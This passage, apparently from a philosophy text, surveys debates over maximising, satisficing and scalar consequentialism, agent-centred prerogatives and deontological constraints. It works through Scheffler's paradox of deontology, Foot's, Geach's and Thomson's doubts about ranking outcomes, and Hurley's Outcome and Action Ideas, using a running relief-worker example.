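Chappell doubts that the contextual account achieves much. He argues that if the conversation determines where the line between right and wrong falls, the line is not something an agent should care about, and a scalar consequentialist might as well talk about better and worse. He proposes a view he calls deontic pluralism, on which maximisers, satisficers and scalar consequentialists are answering different questions and can all be right.

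The scalar part covers the strength of reasons, which increases with the value of the outcome. The maximising part covers what Chappell calls the "ought of most reason", on which a person ought to do whatever she has most reason to do. The satisficing part covers obligation, which Chappell ties to blame and adequate concern, as in his willpower theory. Suppose adequate concern would lead the relief worker to make the ordinary delivery but do no more. She then ought, in the sense of most reason, to seize the lorry, but she has no obligation to do more than make the delivery. Staying at home would be wrong. The gaps of 10, 30 and 60 measure how much the choices between neighbouring options matter. These verdicts are consistent.

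The package has some clear advantages over a pure maximising theory. Chappell thinks it would sound insane to treat someone as a wrongdoer for losing a penny in Utopia, but sensible to say she had slightly more reason to keep it. He also uses the package to explain why killing usually seems worse than letting die. A killer is normally vividly aware of her victim, while most of us rarely think about the distant strangers we could save. Ignoring a need right in front of us shows less concern for others than overlooking a distant one, so it is more likely to deserve blame, even if the results are equally bad.

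Anyone who thinks maximisers and satisficers genuinely disagree about wrongness will say that Chappell has changed the subject. Derek Parfit thought there is an indefinable sense of "wrong", which he expressed as "mustn't-be-done". Chappell argues that consequentialists should find this sense mysterious. If some acts had this property, we would expect a sudden jump in the strength of the reasons against them, but the value of outcomes changes gradually. We would also expect bystanders to be especially keen to prevent such acts, but the choice between phoning Ruth and phoning Miriam suggests that consequentialist bystanders aren't. He therefore takes Norcross's arguments to refute primitive wrongness but not wrongness understood in terms of blame.

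Chappell also denies that "What ought I to do?" has one fixed meaning when people ask it of themselves. Some want to know what would be best, and others want to be sure of acting at least decently. People can aim anywhere between those two standards, and Chappell thinks no further standard settles how high they should aim.

Still, each side has to give something up. Satisficers lose Slote's claim that knowingly settling for less can be perfectly all right. Norcross can accept almost everything about reasons, but would treat the line of adequate concern as part of a useful practice, not as a moral fact in its own right. Maximisers probably concede the most. Moore and Sidgwick held that it is always wrong to knowingly do less than the best, and Chappell leaves them only the claim that it is always worse, which nobody in this dispute denied. If maximisers still insist that the relief worker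 does wrong by making the ordinary delivery, even though she deserves no blame, they mean something that Chappell's three questions don't cover, and they need to explain what it is.

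## Accepting the ranking but denying that it settles what to do

Maximisers, satisficers and scalar consequentialists disagree about the ordinary delivery, but none of them objects to seizing the lorry, which many people would object to first. These people may accept all four numbers, with the violence already subtracted, and still think the relief worker must not take the lorry. They deny that having the best outcome is enough to make an act right.

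Most of them also deny that an act must have the best outcome to be right, so they accept options as well as constraints. An argument for options isn't automatically an argument for constraints, or vice versa.

### Permission to do less than the best

In *Against Maximizing Act-Consequentialism*, Vallentyne (2006) argues that maximisers are wrong about both options and constraints, and starts with options. He takes maximisers to argue that an act is permissible only if moral reasons support it best, and that the value of its consequences is always a moral reason and, apart perhaps from some constraints, the only one. He replies that only some moral reasons, which he calls *insistent*, bear on whether an act is permissible, while non-insistent reasons bear only on how morally desirable it is. For example, he has a non-insistent reason to wrap his wife's birthday present carefully, because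 she will be happier if he does, but he does nothing wrong if he wraps it badly.

A conclusion about permissibility has to rest on insistent reasons, which count towards what one must do. The maximiser therefore has to claim that extra value always provides such reasons, and a satisficer will deny this once the outcome is good enough. Vallentyne also doubts that a permissible act needs the best support rather than just adequate support. These objections don't refute maximising, and he doesn't say they do, but they show that the maximiser's argument assumes much of what the two sides disagree about.

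Vallentyne then complains that standard maximising theories demand excessive sacrifices, leave people too little freedom to choose among permissible acts, and leave no room for supererogation, because no permissible act is ever better than another. These complaints are easy to confuse, so he uses some odd theories to separate them. Ethical egoism demands no excessive sacrifice, but it leaves almost no freedom, since usually only one act is best for the agent. Under what he calls satisficing anti-egoism, an act is permissible if and only if it is among the worst 30 percent for the agent, which leaves plenty of freedom but demands sacrifice. A maximising theory that graded outcomes only as good, neutral or bad would produce many ties at the top and so allow a lot of freedom, but it would still leave no room for supererogatory acts.

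The complaint about sacrifice seems to me the easiest to agree with, at least when the sacrifice is real. If the relief worker could do much more good without sacrificing anything, it's hard to see why she should be morally free to do less. Vallentyne relies on common-sense morality here, and he describes his objections as only presumptive.

### Scheffler's prerogative

Scheffler gives a more definite account of options in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*. He starts by observing that people care about their projects and the people close to them out of all proportion to the importance of those things in an impersonal ranking. Consequentialists nevertheless require people to spend time and energy on their projects in strict proportion to that importance. Scheffler thinks this mismatch is the real source of Bernard Williams's complaint that utilitarianism attacks people's integrity by cutting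 them off from their deepest commitments.

Consequentialists can allow people to attend mainly to themselves when this produces the best results. Sidgwick pointed out that it often does, because each of us usually knows best how to make himself happy. An agent-centred prerogative goes further by allowing people to favour their own concerns even when doing so makes things worse overall.

It can't allow them to do anything whatever. Scheffler considers a "protected zone" in which a person would have to produce the best outcomes half the time and could do as she pleased for the other half. That would divide each person into a perfect consequentialist and a perfect egoist, and would give a sadist free rein during his time off. Scheffler's own version looks at the cost of each choice. A person may bring about an outcome O that isn't the best if, for every better outcome B that she could bring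 about instead,

value of B − value of O ≤ M × (the extra sacrifice that B requires of her).

M is a number that sets how much extra weight the relief worker may give to her own interests. Suppose the delivery would leave her 2 units worse off than staying at home, the night drive 12 and the robbery 17, measured on the same scale as the outcomes.

| Act | Value | Cost to her | M = 3 | M = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
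| Seize the lorry | 100 | 17 | permitted | permitted |
| Drive all night | 90 | 12 | permitted | permitted |
| Ordinary delivery | 60 | 2 | permitted | wrong |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | wrong | wrong |

If M is 3, she may choose the delivery over the night drive, because the night drive is 30 better but requires her to sacrifice 10 more, and 30 is no more than 3 × 10. If M is 2, the limit is 20, so the delivery is wrong. Staying at home is wrong in both cases, because the delivery would add 60 for a sacrifice of only 2. This test is almost the same as the ratio of extra good to extra burden that Weber proposed for satisficers more than forty years later. Scheffler doesn't say how large M should be, or whether some sacrifices are so great that morality can never require them.

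Scheffler's *hybrid* theory has no constraints, so the relief worker may always take the lorry. As with the satisficer's bar, changing M never makes the robbery wrong. If robbing people involved no sacrifice for her, she would have to take it. The prerogative can also excuse harm done for selfish reasons. Suppose she is cold and could steal a stranger's blanket, which would make her 10 better off and the stranger 25 worse off. Leaving the blanket alone would be 15 better overall, but she would forgo a gain of 10. With M at 3 she may steal it, because 15 is less than 3 × 10. Scheffler later modified the prerogative to meet an objection of this kind from Kagan and others. The obvious fix is to withhold the extra weight when she would be harming someone, but that already treats harming as different from failing to help.

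### Honouring a value and promoting it

People who object to the robbery usually think that the lorry's owner has a right that the worker must respect, whether or not respecting it leads to the best results. Philosophers often describe this as the difference between promoting a value and honouring it, terms that owe much to Philip Pettit. A newspaper editor who cares about honesty might promote it by printing one false story that will expose ten dishonest rivals. Another might honour it by refusing to print anything false, even though more lies will circulate as a result. Both editors care about honesty, but they disagree about whether caring about a value means producing as much of it as possible.

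Robert Nozick drew the same distinction for rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He treated rights as *side constraints*, which limit what a person may do in pursuing any goal, including the goal of reducing the total number of rights violations. Adopting that goal instead is sometimes called a utilitarianism of rights. Suppose the relief worker can stop five other drivers from seizing lorries only by seizing one herself. She should do it if her goal is to minimise violations, but she must not if the owner's right is a side constraint. So someone can think that violating rights is the worst thing there is without believing in side constraints.

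Vallentyne grounds constraints in the separateness of persons. Each person has her own life and her own will, so other people may not treat her simply as a means of producing value. He thinks it wrong, for instance, to kill an innocent person against her will to make a million happy people slightly happier. His constraints are also *personal*, meaning that the protected person can lift them. If the lorry's owner freely tells the worker to take it, taking it no longer violates his right. A ban on killing that ignored consent would forbid voluntary euthanasia, and Vallentyne thinks it would fail to respect the person it was meant to protect. For beings who can't give consent, such as young children and some animals, he is inclined to think the constraint protects their interests instead.

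### What the ranking still does

The ranking still matters. Once a constraint has ruled out the robbery, the worker can use the numbers to see which of the remaining acts is best, and how much good she gives up if she uses an option to make the delivery. Vallentyne rejects maximising but grants that the value of consequences is at least sometimes an insistent reason.

The ranking can also override a constraint. Absolutists believe that some constraints hold whatever the consequences. In Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, Ivan asks his brother whether he would agree to torture one child to death if this would make everyone happy. Many people who aren't absolutists would refuse. Scheffler notes that an absolutist must also refuse to torture the child even if that were the only way to save everyone else in the world from being tortured to death. *Consequentialism and Side Constraints* (2009)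 examines five ways absolutists might deal with high-stakes cases and finds none satisfactory.

Moderate deontologists hold that a constraint may be violated when enough is at stake. Some would allow this only to avert a catastrophe. Others, in Scheffler's illustration, would allow one violation to prevent twenty but not to prevent three. According to *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement*, virtually all deontologists accept some threshold, and many would agree that one may, or even must, kill an innocent person to save a thousand.

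Moderates then have to say where the threshold is. If it is a thousand lives, killing one person to save 999 is wrong, but killing one to save a thousand is permissible. This looks as arbitrary as the satisficer's bar, and it could give someone who wanted to do the killing a motive to endanger a thousandth person. Cook defends moderate deontology against this sort of worry and proposes to locate thresholds by a democratic appeal to people's moral intuitions. That would produce a number, but the majority might be wrong about it. I think a moderate does better to say that the threshold is vague, as McElwee says of the satisficer's bar. Many sensible rules have vague limits, and we can still easily tell three lives from a billion.

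The moderate also has a different threshold from the satisficer, who asks only whether the outcome is good enough. The moderate asks whether the gain is large enough to justify how the agent would bring it about. So the moderate can forbid the worker to seize a lorry for an outcome worth 100 when the night drive would bring about one worth 90, but allow it if seizing the lorry would bring about one worth 100,000.

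### The paradox of deontology

Constraints have a long-standing problem, which Scheffler reduces to a case with six agents and six victims. If one agent doesn't harm an undeserving person, five other agents will each inflict the same harm on someone just as undeserving. The agent has no other way to stop them, and nothing else of moral importance depends on the choice. Someone who believes in a constraint against this kind of harm thinks that there are cases like this in which the agent must not inflict it. But if these acts are so objectionable, why forbid the one that would leave us with fewer of them? (A believer in high thresholds can't escape by allowing a violation to prevent five others, because the same question arises for any number below the threshold.)

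The badness of the act can't explain why we shouldn't commit one to prevent five, since five such acts are at least as bad as one. Scheffler shows that the problem remains whichever bad feature of the act we pick. If it's bad to treat someone as a means, five people will suffer that treatment instead of one. If harming someone corrupts the relationship between agent and victim, five relationships will be corrupted instead of one. The duty not to harm may well be stronger than the duty to prevent harm, but the critic wants to know why.

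In his 1985 paper, Scheffler traces the puzzle to maximising rationality, a principle that we use all the time and that a constraint seems to conflict with. Foot thought the puzzle depended on the assumption that we can rank whole states of affairs, but Scheffler thinks it survives without any ranking. He thinks it arises for anyone who accepts that violations are objectionable and that fewer will occur if the agent commits one.

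According to Scheffler, a satisfying defence of constraints could take one of two forms. It could show that constraints don't really conflict with maximising rationality. Or it could accept the conflict and show that constraints express another kind of rationality, which we also recognise and which limits the scope of maximising.

One attempted reconciliation holds that a constraint gives each person a goal of her own. The relief worker's goal is that *she* doesn't rob anyone, and she has no goal of reducing the number of robberies. Egoism has this structure, and nobody finds it paradoxical that an egoist pursues her own advantage even when this leaves fewer people able to pursue theirs. Scheffler thinks that deontologists can't borrow this answer. They want to tell people not to rob even when robbery would benefit them, so they have to appeal to a point of view wider than the robber's own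 interests. From that point of view robberies are objectionable, and it seems preferable that fewer happen.

The defender could then admit that the worker has both goals and treat the constraint as an ordinary trade-off in which her own goal comes first. Scheffler answers that the two goals aren't independent. The worker's reason not to rob people seems to come from the general objection to robbery, so it would be strange for her own goal to override the general goal it is based on. He concludes that a successful reconciliation must identify a reason for the constraint beyond the fact that violations are objectionable.

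He doesn't claim that no such reason exists, only that he couldn't find one, whereas he did find a rationale for the prerogative. That rationale doesn't support constraints. A constraint frees the worker from having to produce the best outcome by forbidding her to produce it, but a permission not to produce it would also free her, so the case for freeing her isn't a case for forbidding anything. A defender of constraints also can't say that pursuing the best outcome is alien to a person's own point of view, since people can care about the general good as deeply as they care about their friends.

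Scheffler thinks the other kind of defence must do more than point out that constraints feel natural. Maximising feels natural too, so stopping there would leave our practical reasoning "at war with itself".

### Attempts to explain the constraint

A constraint on breaking promises is fairly easy to explain. If I have promised to help Ann move house, I owe the help to her. My reason for going isn't that the world should contain as few broken promises as possible. Suppose that by letting Ann down I could get five strangers to keep their promises to five other people. That might be a good thing to do, but I would still owe Ann my help, and it isn't puzzling that I should put that obligation first. Scheffler's claim that my goal of keeping my own promises gets its importance from the general goal of reducing broken promises looks wrong here.

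This seems to remove the puzzle for promises, but the duty not to kill is harder to explain. Nobody acquires that duty by making an agreement with a particular person, and all six potential victims have the same claim on everyone. If the point of the duty is to protect human life, killing one person to save five seems to serve that purpose, so a defender has to say that the duty has some other point.

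Nozick suggested that side constraints reflect the Kantian principle that people are ends, not merely means, and that "individuals are inviolable". Scheffler objects that the other five are just as inviolable, and someone will violate them if the agent holds back. If Nozick meant that violation is very bad, this objection is decisive. He might instead have meant that inviolability limits what each agent may do to the person in front of her, and is not a state for agents to bring about. Then the objection fails, but the principle comes close to restating the constraint. Nozick also argued that a person may reasonably accept pain at the dentist's for her own later benefit, but that society isn't a larger person who can make the same kind of trade. This is a good argument against treating the victim's loss as if someone had compensated her for it. But each of the five also has only one life,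 and nobody will compensate them either, so Nozick's reply doesn't solve the puzzle on its own.

Frances Kamm developed the idea of inviolability in the 1990s, and her account is probably the best attempt to remove the puzzle. She asks what others may do to people, rather than what happens to them. If it were permissible to kill one person to prevent five killings, everyone, including the five, would be someone whom others may kill for that purpose. If it is impermissible, everyone has a higher moral status. The five will die, but they keep the status that makes killing them wrong. The agent couldn't protect that status by killing the one, because if the killing were permissible, nobody would have the status. The constraint therefore doesn't prevent her from achieving any goal.

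Critics such as Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen reply that people might have a different kind of high status. If morality allowed or required us to kill one to save five, each of us would be someone whom others may not so easily leave to die, and it isn't clear that this is a lower status than inviolability. Moreover, even if it would be good to be inviolable, that doesn't show that we are. Kamm's argument removes the puzzle for people who already believe that persons are inviolable, but it doesn't give others a reason to believe it.

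In a 1997 paper subtitled *Clearing the Air of Paradox*, Paul Hurley argues, roughly, that constraints look paradoxical only to someone who supposes that moral reasons must come from an impersonal assessment of what happens. Scheffler gives up that supposition when he defends the prerogative, so he can't easily rely on it against constraints. He could draw on his earlier remarks to answer that the puzzle rests on a general principle about pursuing goals, not a specifically consequentialist one. But that principle applies only if the point of the constraint is to reduce violations, which Hurley questions. I think Hurley shows that constraints needn't be irrational. This removes the appearance of contradiction but doesn't supply the positive rationale that Scheffler also asked for.

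Vallentyne distinguishes several versions of the charge that constraints are irrational. He rejects the claim that one should always murder one innocent person to prevent four murders, on the ground that "What matters is the respect of persons" and not respect for the constraint. He takes more seriously a version in which all the violations have the same victim. Suppose that if Smith steals $100 from Jones now, Smith will steal from Jones less often in total. The separateness of persons can't explain why Smith mustn't do it, because nobody loses out for anyone else's sake. Vallentyne allows that forbidding the theft may be irrational, and says that if so, constraints are conditional and don't apply to such cases.

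People who believe in constraints also disagree about whether an agent may violate one to prevent more violations of her own later. Vallentyne thinks that Jones may not kill Smith to avoid killing four other people later, because this fails to respect Smith. Hammerton (2020), in *Deontic Constraints are Maximizing Rules*, disagrees and treats a constraint as a requirement that each agent minimise her own violations. This reconciles constraints with maximising by making the goal agent-relative, so that the relief worker aims to commit as few robberies as possible herself. But Scheffler has already asked why this goal should take priority over reducing everyone's robberies, and calling the rule a maximising one doesn't answer him.

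In *Civic Trust*, Preston-Roedder finds earlier rationales for the agent's refusal inadequate and looks for a better one in the trust that people place in one another. Any such account has to explain why the one victim's trust counts for more than the trust of the five, or else show that the agent's refusal isn't a way of weighing them.

### Would ordinary people break a rule to reduce breaches of it?

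Philosophers on both sides say that constraints are part of common sense. Lopez, Zamzow and colleagues (2009), in *Side Constraints and the Structure of Commonsense Ethics*, tested this with people who weren't philosophers. As May (2014) describes the design in *Moral Judgment and Deontology*, participants read short stories in which the main character could break a commitment of his own, such as a promise, to help another person keep a larger number of commitments. They tended to say that he shouldn't. In contrasting stories, the character had to break one commitment to keep a larger number of his own commitments to other people, and they tended to say that he should.

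So participants were willing to minimise breaches when all the breaches would be the character's own, but not when the others would be someone else's. This fits Hammerton's reading of a constraint better than Vallentyne's, at least for commitments. But May notes that some of the differences were rather small, especially in the second experiment, and that each participant saw both kinds of story, which may have led people to guess what the experimenters wanted. The stories were also about keeping commitments, where a constraint is easiest to explain, so they are weak evidence about whether people would kill one person to prevent five murders.

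Psychologists have far more data on killing, but most of it comes from trolley cases. In a study by Marc Hauser and colleagues with thousands of participants, which May also reports, 85 percent said it was permissible to divert a runaway train away from five people and towards one. Only 12 percent said it was permissible to push a large man off a bridge to stop the train. This is strong evidence that ordinary people believe in some constraint against harm, but it isn't evidence about minimising violations, because a runaway train doesn't violate anyone's rights.

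It is also unclear what the constraint is. If people objected to using someone as a means, as Nozick's principle suggests, they should also object to diverting the train onto a side track that loops back to the main one, so that only the man's body will stop it from killing the five. In Hauser's study, 56 percent still thought this was permissible. In a matching case, a heavy object behind the man would have stopped the train anyway, so his death was only a side effect, and 72 percent thought diverting the train was permissible. This difference fits Nozick's principle but is much smaller than the one between 85 and 12 percent, and Joshua Greene and colleagues found no significant difference when they tested very similar cases. Greene's participants were also less willing to approve of killing the man when it involved *personal force*, meaning force that comes directly from the agent's muscles,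 as in a push. If personal force partly drives these judgments, some of them will be hard to defend, since few people think that muscle power matters morally.

People's constraints are rarely absolute. Nichols and Mallon (2006), in *Moral dilemmas and moral rules*, found that people distinguish between whether an act breaks a moral rule and whether it is wrong all things considered. According to May, few people object to sacrificing one person to save something like a billion, especially if that person would otherwise die as well. This is how a moderate deontologist thinks, since the rule still applies but is outweighed. *Sidetracked by trolleys* reports that very few of the people who approve of killing one to save five do so in every dilemma, so they probably haven't rejected the rule and may only think it is weaker than other people do. The strength of the rule also depends on the victim.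 Caviola et al. (2020) found that people's constraints against harming one to help others are strongest for humans, followed by dogs, chimpanzees, pigs and inanimate objects.

In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues suggest that learners may reasonably conclude from the evidence they get that rules forbid acts rather than set targets. They appeal to the "size principle", which psychologists also use to explain how children learn words. If two hypotheses both fit the examples, each example adds support for the narrower one. Suppose a rule against hitting covers 10 kinds of behaviour, and a wider rule that also forbids letting others hit covers 20. If a child hears of breaches picked at random, each kind has a probability of 1/10 under the narrow rule and 1/20 under the wide one. After five examples, all of people hitting, the evidence favours the narrow rule by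 2⁵, or 32 to 1.

In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) report that participants needed only one example of a person intentionally causing an outcome to infer that a rule prohibited causing it but not allowing it. One example seems too little for the size principle alone to explain this. They propose that people have already learned that most rules are about acts, and expect the next one to be the same. If this is right, belief in constraints doesn't have to be innate or come from a burst of emotion. But a child who correctly learns which rules her community follows hasn't learned whether it is right to follow them. Scheffler could accept the whole account and still ask why the community's rule against killing isn't a rule for reducing killings.

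## Doubting that outcomes can be ranked in the way required

Nozick, Kamm and most other defenders of constraints grant that the relief worker's seizing the lorry has the best outcome, and then argue that she mustn't do it. Philippa Foot thought this conceded too much. Once we agree that the outcome worth 100 is better than the one worth 90, with everything included, anyone who refuses to rob the stranger has chosen the worse over the better, and Foot thought consequentialism was then bound to seem compelling. She wanted to reject the assignment of such numbers to outcomes. Philosophers thought they needed arguments to show that people may sometimes put their own projects first, and Foot took this as a sign of the theory's grip.

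### Foot on benevolence and justice

Foot set out her argument in *Utilitarianism and the Virtues* (1983, expanded 1985). She accepted that states of affairs can sometimes be compared. The proper aim of benevolence is the good of others, and a benevolent person will often think about what would be best for people in general. If rescuers can ride out to either a large group or a small one, a benevolent person will want them to go to the large one. Here "better state of affairs" gets a clear meaning from what such a person wants for others.

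But benevolence is only one of the virtues. A just person also tells the truth, respects rights and shares things out fairly. These requirements limit what people may do out of benevolence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) describes a pair of cases that Foot used elsewhere. You are driving a jeep along the shore as the tide comes in. In one case you can save either one stranded person or five others. In the other you can reach the five only by running over a man and killing him. Foot thought that you may save the five in the first case but not in the second. She also held that people who hold back only because justice requires it are no less charitable.

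Foot then takes the step that her opponents dispute. If "better state of affairs" gets its moral meaning from what a benevolent person may aim at, and a benevolent person may not aim at an injustice, then we can't apply the phrase to an unjust act together with its results. The driver who refuses to run the man over therefore hasn't chosen the worse state of affairs. A consequentialist who insists that he has is either talking nonsense or giving "better" a special meaning taken from consequentialism, so people who don't accept the theory have no reason to be troubled by the accusation.

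On this view, we can keep the relief worker's figures of 90, 60 and 0, but we can't give the robbery a figure. Subtracting more for the violence wouldn't help, because any figure would place the robbery in the ranking. Foot added that a benevolent person doesn't wish for a killing that would minimise killings, whoever would carry it out. So she would presumably also reject the suggestion that a villager may prefer the outcome in which the worker takes the lorry while thinking it wrong for the worker to take it.

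It isn't entirely clear whether Foot thought the comparison has no meaning when the act is unjust, or only that we shouldn't make it. In 1983 she wrote that the expression "has no meaning" when we apply it to a forbidden act together with its consequences. She dropped that passage from the 1985 version but still wrote that it "will not be possible to ask" which state of affairs is better. Scheffler, who compares the two texts, thinks her position is broadly the same in both. The milder reading is easier to defend but achieves less. If the comparison makes sense and is merely improper, the consequentialist can still ask how it would come out, and the worker faces the same problem as before.

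### Scheffler's replies

Scheffler replied that we understand such comparisons of outcomes perfectly well. Some people think it meaningless to add up the benefits and harms of different people, but Foot wasn't one of them, as she spoke freely of maximum welfare. Many moral dilemmas are conflicts between someone's rights and the general well-being, and even people who aren't consequentialists naturally say in such cases that violating the rights would produce better results on the whole.

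This seems right, and it is a serious problem for the 1983 version. Suppose we learn that a driver robbed a stranger of his lorry last year, and that two hundred people are alive because of it. We can sensibly ask whether it's better that this happened, even if we are sure he shouldn't have done it. Foot could answer that we are really asking whether the robbery did more good than harm to the people affected, which leaves out its injustice. But then "better" has a clear sense, and she can only object that it isn't the sense the consequentialist needs.

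That answer has some force, however. If "better" just means "containing more welfare", the claim that we may never choose the worse means that we may never choose less total welfare, which is a controversial moral principle that nobody would find spellbinding. If "better" means "better all things considered, including the injustice", the claim sounds like a truism again, but it's no longer obvious that the outcome with the robbery is better. The consequentialist needs an argument to get from the first meaning to the second. So Foot may have been wrong about what we can understand and still right that the ranking assumes more than it seems to.

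Scheffler also denied that the puzzle about constraints depends on ranking states of affairs, since we can state it by counting robberies and adding only that robberies are objectionable, in the modest sense that it would be morally preferable if none happened.

Scheffler expected that Foot might deny even that robberies in general are regrettable, but he thought the consequences for her view would be unacceptable. She could perhaps say that the virtues are traits that help a person to live a life that is good for her, and that the prohibition on robbery rests only on the agent's own good. But then robbing a stranger would ultimately be wrong because it's bad for the robber to be that sort of person, an explanation that leaves out the stranger. If she said instead that it's bad to be a robber *because* robbery is wrong, she would need some independent standard of wrongness, which would bring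 back the general objection to robbery. Scheffler wasn't sure that Foot would make either claim.

His modest premise, that no robberies would be preferable to some, is slightly weaker than he needs, because it doesn't strictly follow that one would be preferable to five. Still, most people would take the further step, and Foot had done something similar herself. In the 1967 paper that introduced the trolley problem, she considered a driver who must steer a trolley into either five people or one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, she thought that he would violate someone's right not to be interfered with whichever way he steered, and that he should therefore minimise the violations. She evidently thought it meaningful to count violations, but she would have to say that the count matters only when the agent can't avoid committing one. This position is consistent, but it just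 restates the constraint, so refusing to rank outcomes doesn't remove the puzzle.

Finally, Scheffler thought Foot had made it mysterious why anyone takes consequentialism seriously. Foot began by admitting that utilitarianism haunts even people who don't believe in it, but it is hard to see why it would if the consequentialist's question is either nonsense or private jargon.

This is the least convincing of his replies, because confused questions often trouble people, and some of the most troubling questions in philosophy may be confused. Foot also had a natural explanation, that we start from cases where only benevolence matters, such as the two groups awaiting rescue, and carry the same thinking over to cases where justice matters too. Scheffler's own explanation, that consequentialism draws on maximising rationality, could also be true.

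In a 2002 conversation published in Voorhoeve's *The Grammar of Goodness* (2009), Foot credited the philosopher Warren Quinn with asking why we should care so much about acting rationally if a despicable act can be rational too. She concluded that a theory of rationality has to pass the test of morality, so we shouldn't start with such a theory and test morality against it. If so, a conflict between constraints and maximising rationality might count against maximising rationality. This would be the kind of defence Scheffler had left open, on which constraints express another form of rationality. But a critic who finds constraints puzzling will still want to know what they are for, and may think Foot hasn't explained this.

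### Good in what way?

In the same conversation, Voorhoeve asked Foot why she hadn't based morality on ideas like good states of affairs. She answered that she couldn't get her feet on the ground with "good" in the abstract. Peter Geach and Judith Jarvis Thomson turned this unease into a general claim about the word "good".

In *Good and Evil* (1956), Geach distinguished two kinds of adjective. A red car is a car and is red, so one person could see from a distance that it is red, a colour-blind friend could see that it is a car, and they could put the two facts together. "Big" works differently, because a big flea is only big for a flea. Geach thought that "good" is like "big". We can't learn from one person that something is good and from another that it is a car, and conclude that it is a good car. On his view, we have to know what kind of thing it is before we can know what would make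 it good.

Geach concludes that there is something wrong with calling an event good or bad unless the context tells us what sort of assessment we are making. Being murdered was bad for Caesar as a living creature, and the murder may have been a good or bad act by his killers, but Geach thought it senseless to ask whether it was a good or bad event. The word "event" is too empty to supply a standard, and "outcome" seems no better. Knowing what a toaster is for tells us roughly what a good toaster would be like, but knowing that an outcome is everything that will be the case if an agent does something tells us nothing about what a good outcome would be like.

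Thomson argued from the 1990s onwards that everything good is good in some way. Things can be good for someone, good at something or good to eat, but nothing is just good. Maximising consequentialists tell us to produce as much good as possible, and if Thomson is right, there is no such thing to produce. Her argument also applies to consequentialists who have given up maximising. Norcross, for example, relies as much as Sidgwick did on facts about how much better one world is than another.

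Consequentialists have two main ways to answer. One is to specify the way in which an outcome is good. In Cummiskey's example, the lives of A and B rate either 10 and 2 or 5 each. The first scenario is better for A and worse for B, and Thomson would ask what it could mean to call it simply better. A classical utilitarian can reply that it contains more well-being, 12 rather than 10, which is intelligible, assuming that we can add the ratings. But "always produce the larger total" is then a substantive moral rule that needs defending, and the thought that we should prefer the better to the worse no longer supports it.

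Another way is to explain "better" in terms of preference, so that one outcome is better than another if an informed and impartial judge ought to prefer it. This makes sense of the comparison without supposing that anything is simply good. It also resembles Foot's account, with an impartial judge in place of her benevolent person. Foot could ask whether this judge is also just, and if so, whether she would prefer that someone rob the lorry's owner. A consequentialist might say that the judge weighs the injustice as one bad thing among others. That may be correct, but it isn't part of what "impartial" means.

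We often rank outcomes, by lives saved or by money raised, and Geach and Thomson don't prove that we can't. Their arguments challenge anyone who wants a ranking that is neutral between moral theories and also has obvious authority over what we should do.

### The best thing to do and the best outcome

Paul Hurley allows that some outcomes may be better than others, and objects to the step from there to what we should do. Hurley (2017), in *Why Consequentialism's "Compelling Idea" Is Not*, starts from a thought that almost everyone accepts, that it is always permissible to do what's best. He then points out that we can understand it in two ways:

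- **The Outcome Idea.** It is always permissible to do what brings about the best outcome.
- **The Action Idea.** It is always permissible to do what it is best to do, meaning what one has the best reasons to do.

Consequentialists usually present the Outcome Idea as the starting point. Hurley thinks it gets its appeal from the Action Idea, which is the one people find obvious. It would be odd to tell someone that she shouldn't have done something and then add that she had conclusive reasons to do it. We also regularly call actions better or worse without ranking outcomes. Donald Davidson, for instance, described weakness of will as doing one thing while judging that it would be better to do another.

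The Action Idea fits easily with constraints. Suppose that unless I break a promise, two other people will break theirs. Hurley says that their broken promises would be a reason to blame them, but not a decisive reason for me to break mine. The best thing for me to do is keep my promise, even though fewer people would break promises if I broke mine. Similarly, the relief worker could agree that robbing the stranger has the best outcome and still say that driving all night is the best thing to do, which is the sense of "best" that matters on the Action Idea.

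Satisficing and Scheffler's hybrid theory don't require maximising, but both include the Outcome Idea. Satisficers hold that the best outcome is always good enough, and the hybrid theory always permits people to produce it. If people find the Outcome Idea compelling only because they confuse it with the Action Idea, these theories lose some of their support too.

But the Action Idea has almost no content until someone says what makes reasons good. A consequentialist can accept it and add that the best reasons are always reasons to produce the best outcome. Hurley agrees that this position is possible, and says only that it needs an argument. He quotes David Wiggins, who accused consequentialists of "stealing the conclusion" they ought to argue for. Hurley's distinction also does little against Scheffler's version of the puzzle, which Scheffler states by counting violations, without mentioning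 the best outcome.

Suppose I say that I mustn't murder because murder shows profound disrespect for the victim. A consequentialist may take me to mean that such disrespect is a bad thing to happen, and that I shouldn't murder because I would be making it happen. If so, I should apparently be willing to murder once to prevent three murders. In *Against The Tyranny of Outcomes* (2024), Hurley thinks this reading gets the explanation backwards. He argues that murders and broken promises are bad things to happen because people have decisive reasons not to murder or break promises. Scheffler suspected that my goal of not breaking promises derives from a general objection to broken promises. If Hurley is right, the general objection derives from each person's reasons not to break them.

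Hurley traces the mistake to what he calls the Outcome-Centred Constraint on Value, the assumption that, for anything we value, rankings of outcomes can fully capture, without distortion, how it bears on what we should do. Consequentialists can value almost anything and still accept this assumption. Someone who thinks that only friendship matters accepts it if she thinks that the way to value friendship is to promote it. Hurley replies that if I value a friendship, I have reason to be there for my friend, even when I could bring about more or better friendships by letting him down. He also thinks it is misleading to say, as philosophers often do, that Kantians put the right before the good, because Kantians explain our duties by the value of persons and of freedom, and reject only the assumption that we must respond to those values by promoting outcomes.

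Many consequentialists would say that they don't assume this but conclude it after examining the alternatives. One can also overstate how often outcomes fail to capture our reasons. Hurley discusses Elizabeth Anderson's claim that anyone who considers only the difference her own ballot will make should stay at home if voting is at all inconvenient. That doesn't always follow. Suppose a vote has one chance in ten million of deciding an election, and the better result is worth £100 to each of 50 million people. The expected benefit of voting is then £500, which is well worth a walk to the polling station. Hurley could reply that citizens should do their fair share even when one side is certain to win by a landslide. Consequentialists find that harder to explain, but some people doubt that it's true.

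### Does every action aim at an outcome?

If the Outcome Idea isn't obvious in itself, Hurley thinks so many philosophers accept it because they have a mistaken picture of what it is to act. On this picture, whenever people act, they are trying to make some state of affairs obtain. If that were so, reasons for action would presumably all be reasons to make states of affairs obtain, and the best reasons would favour the best of them.

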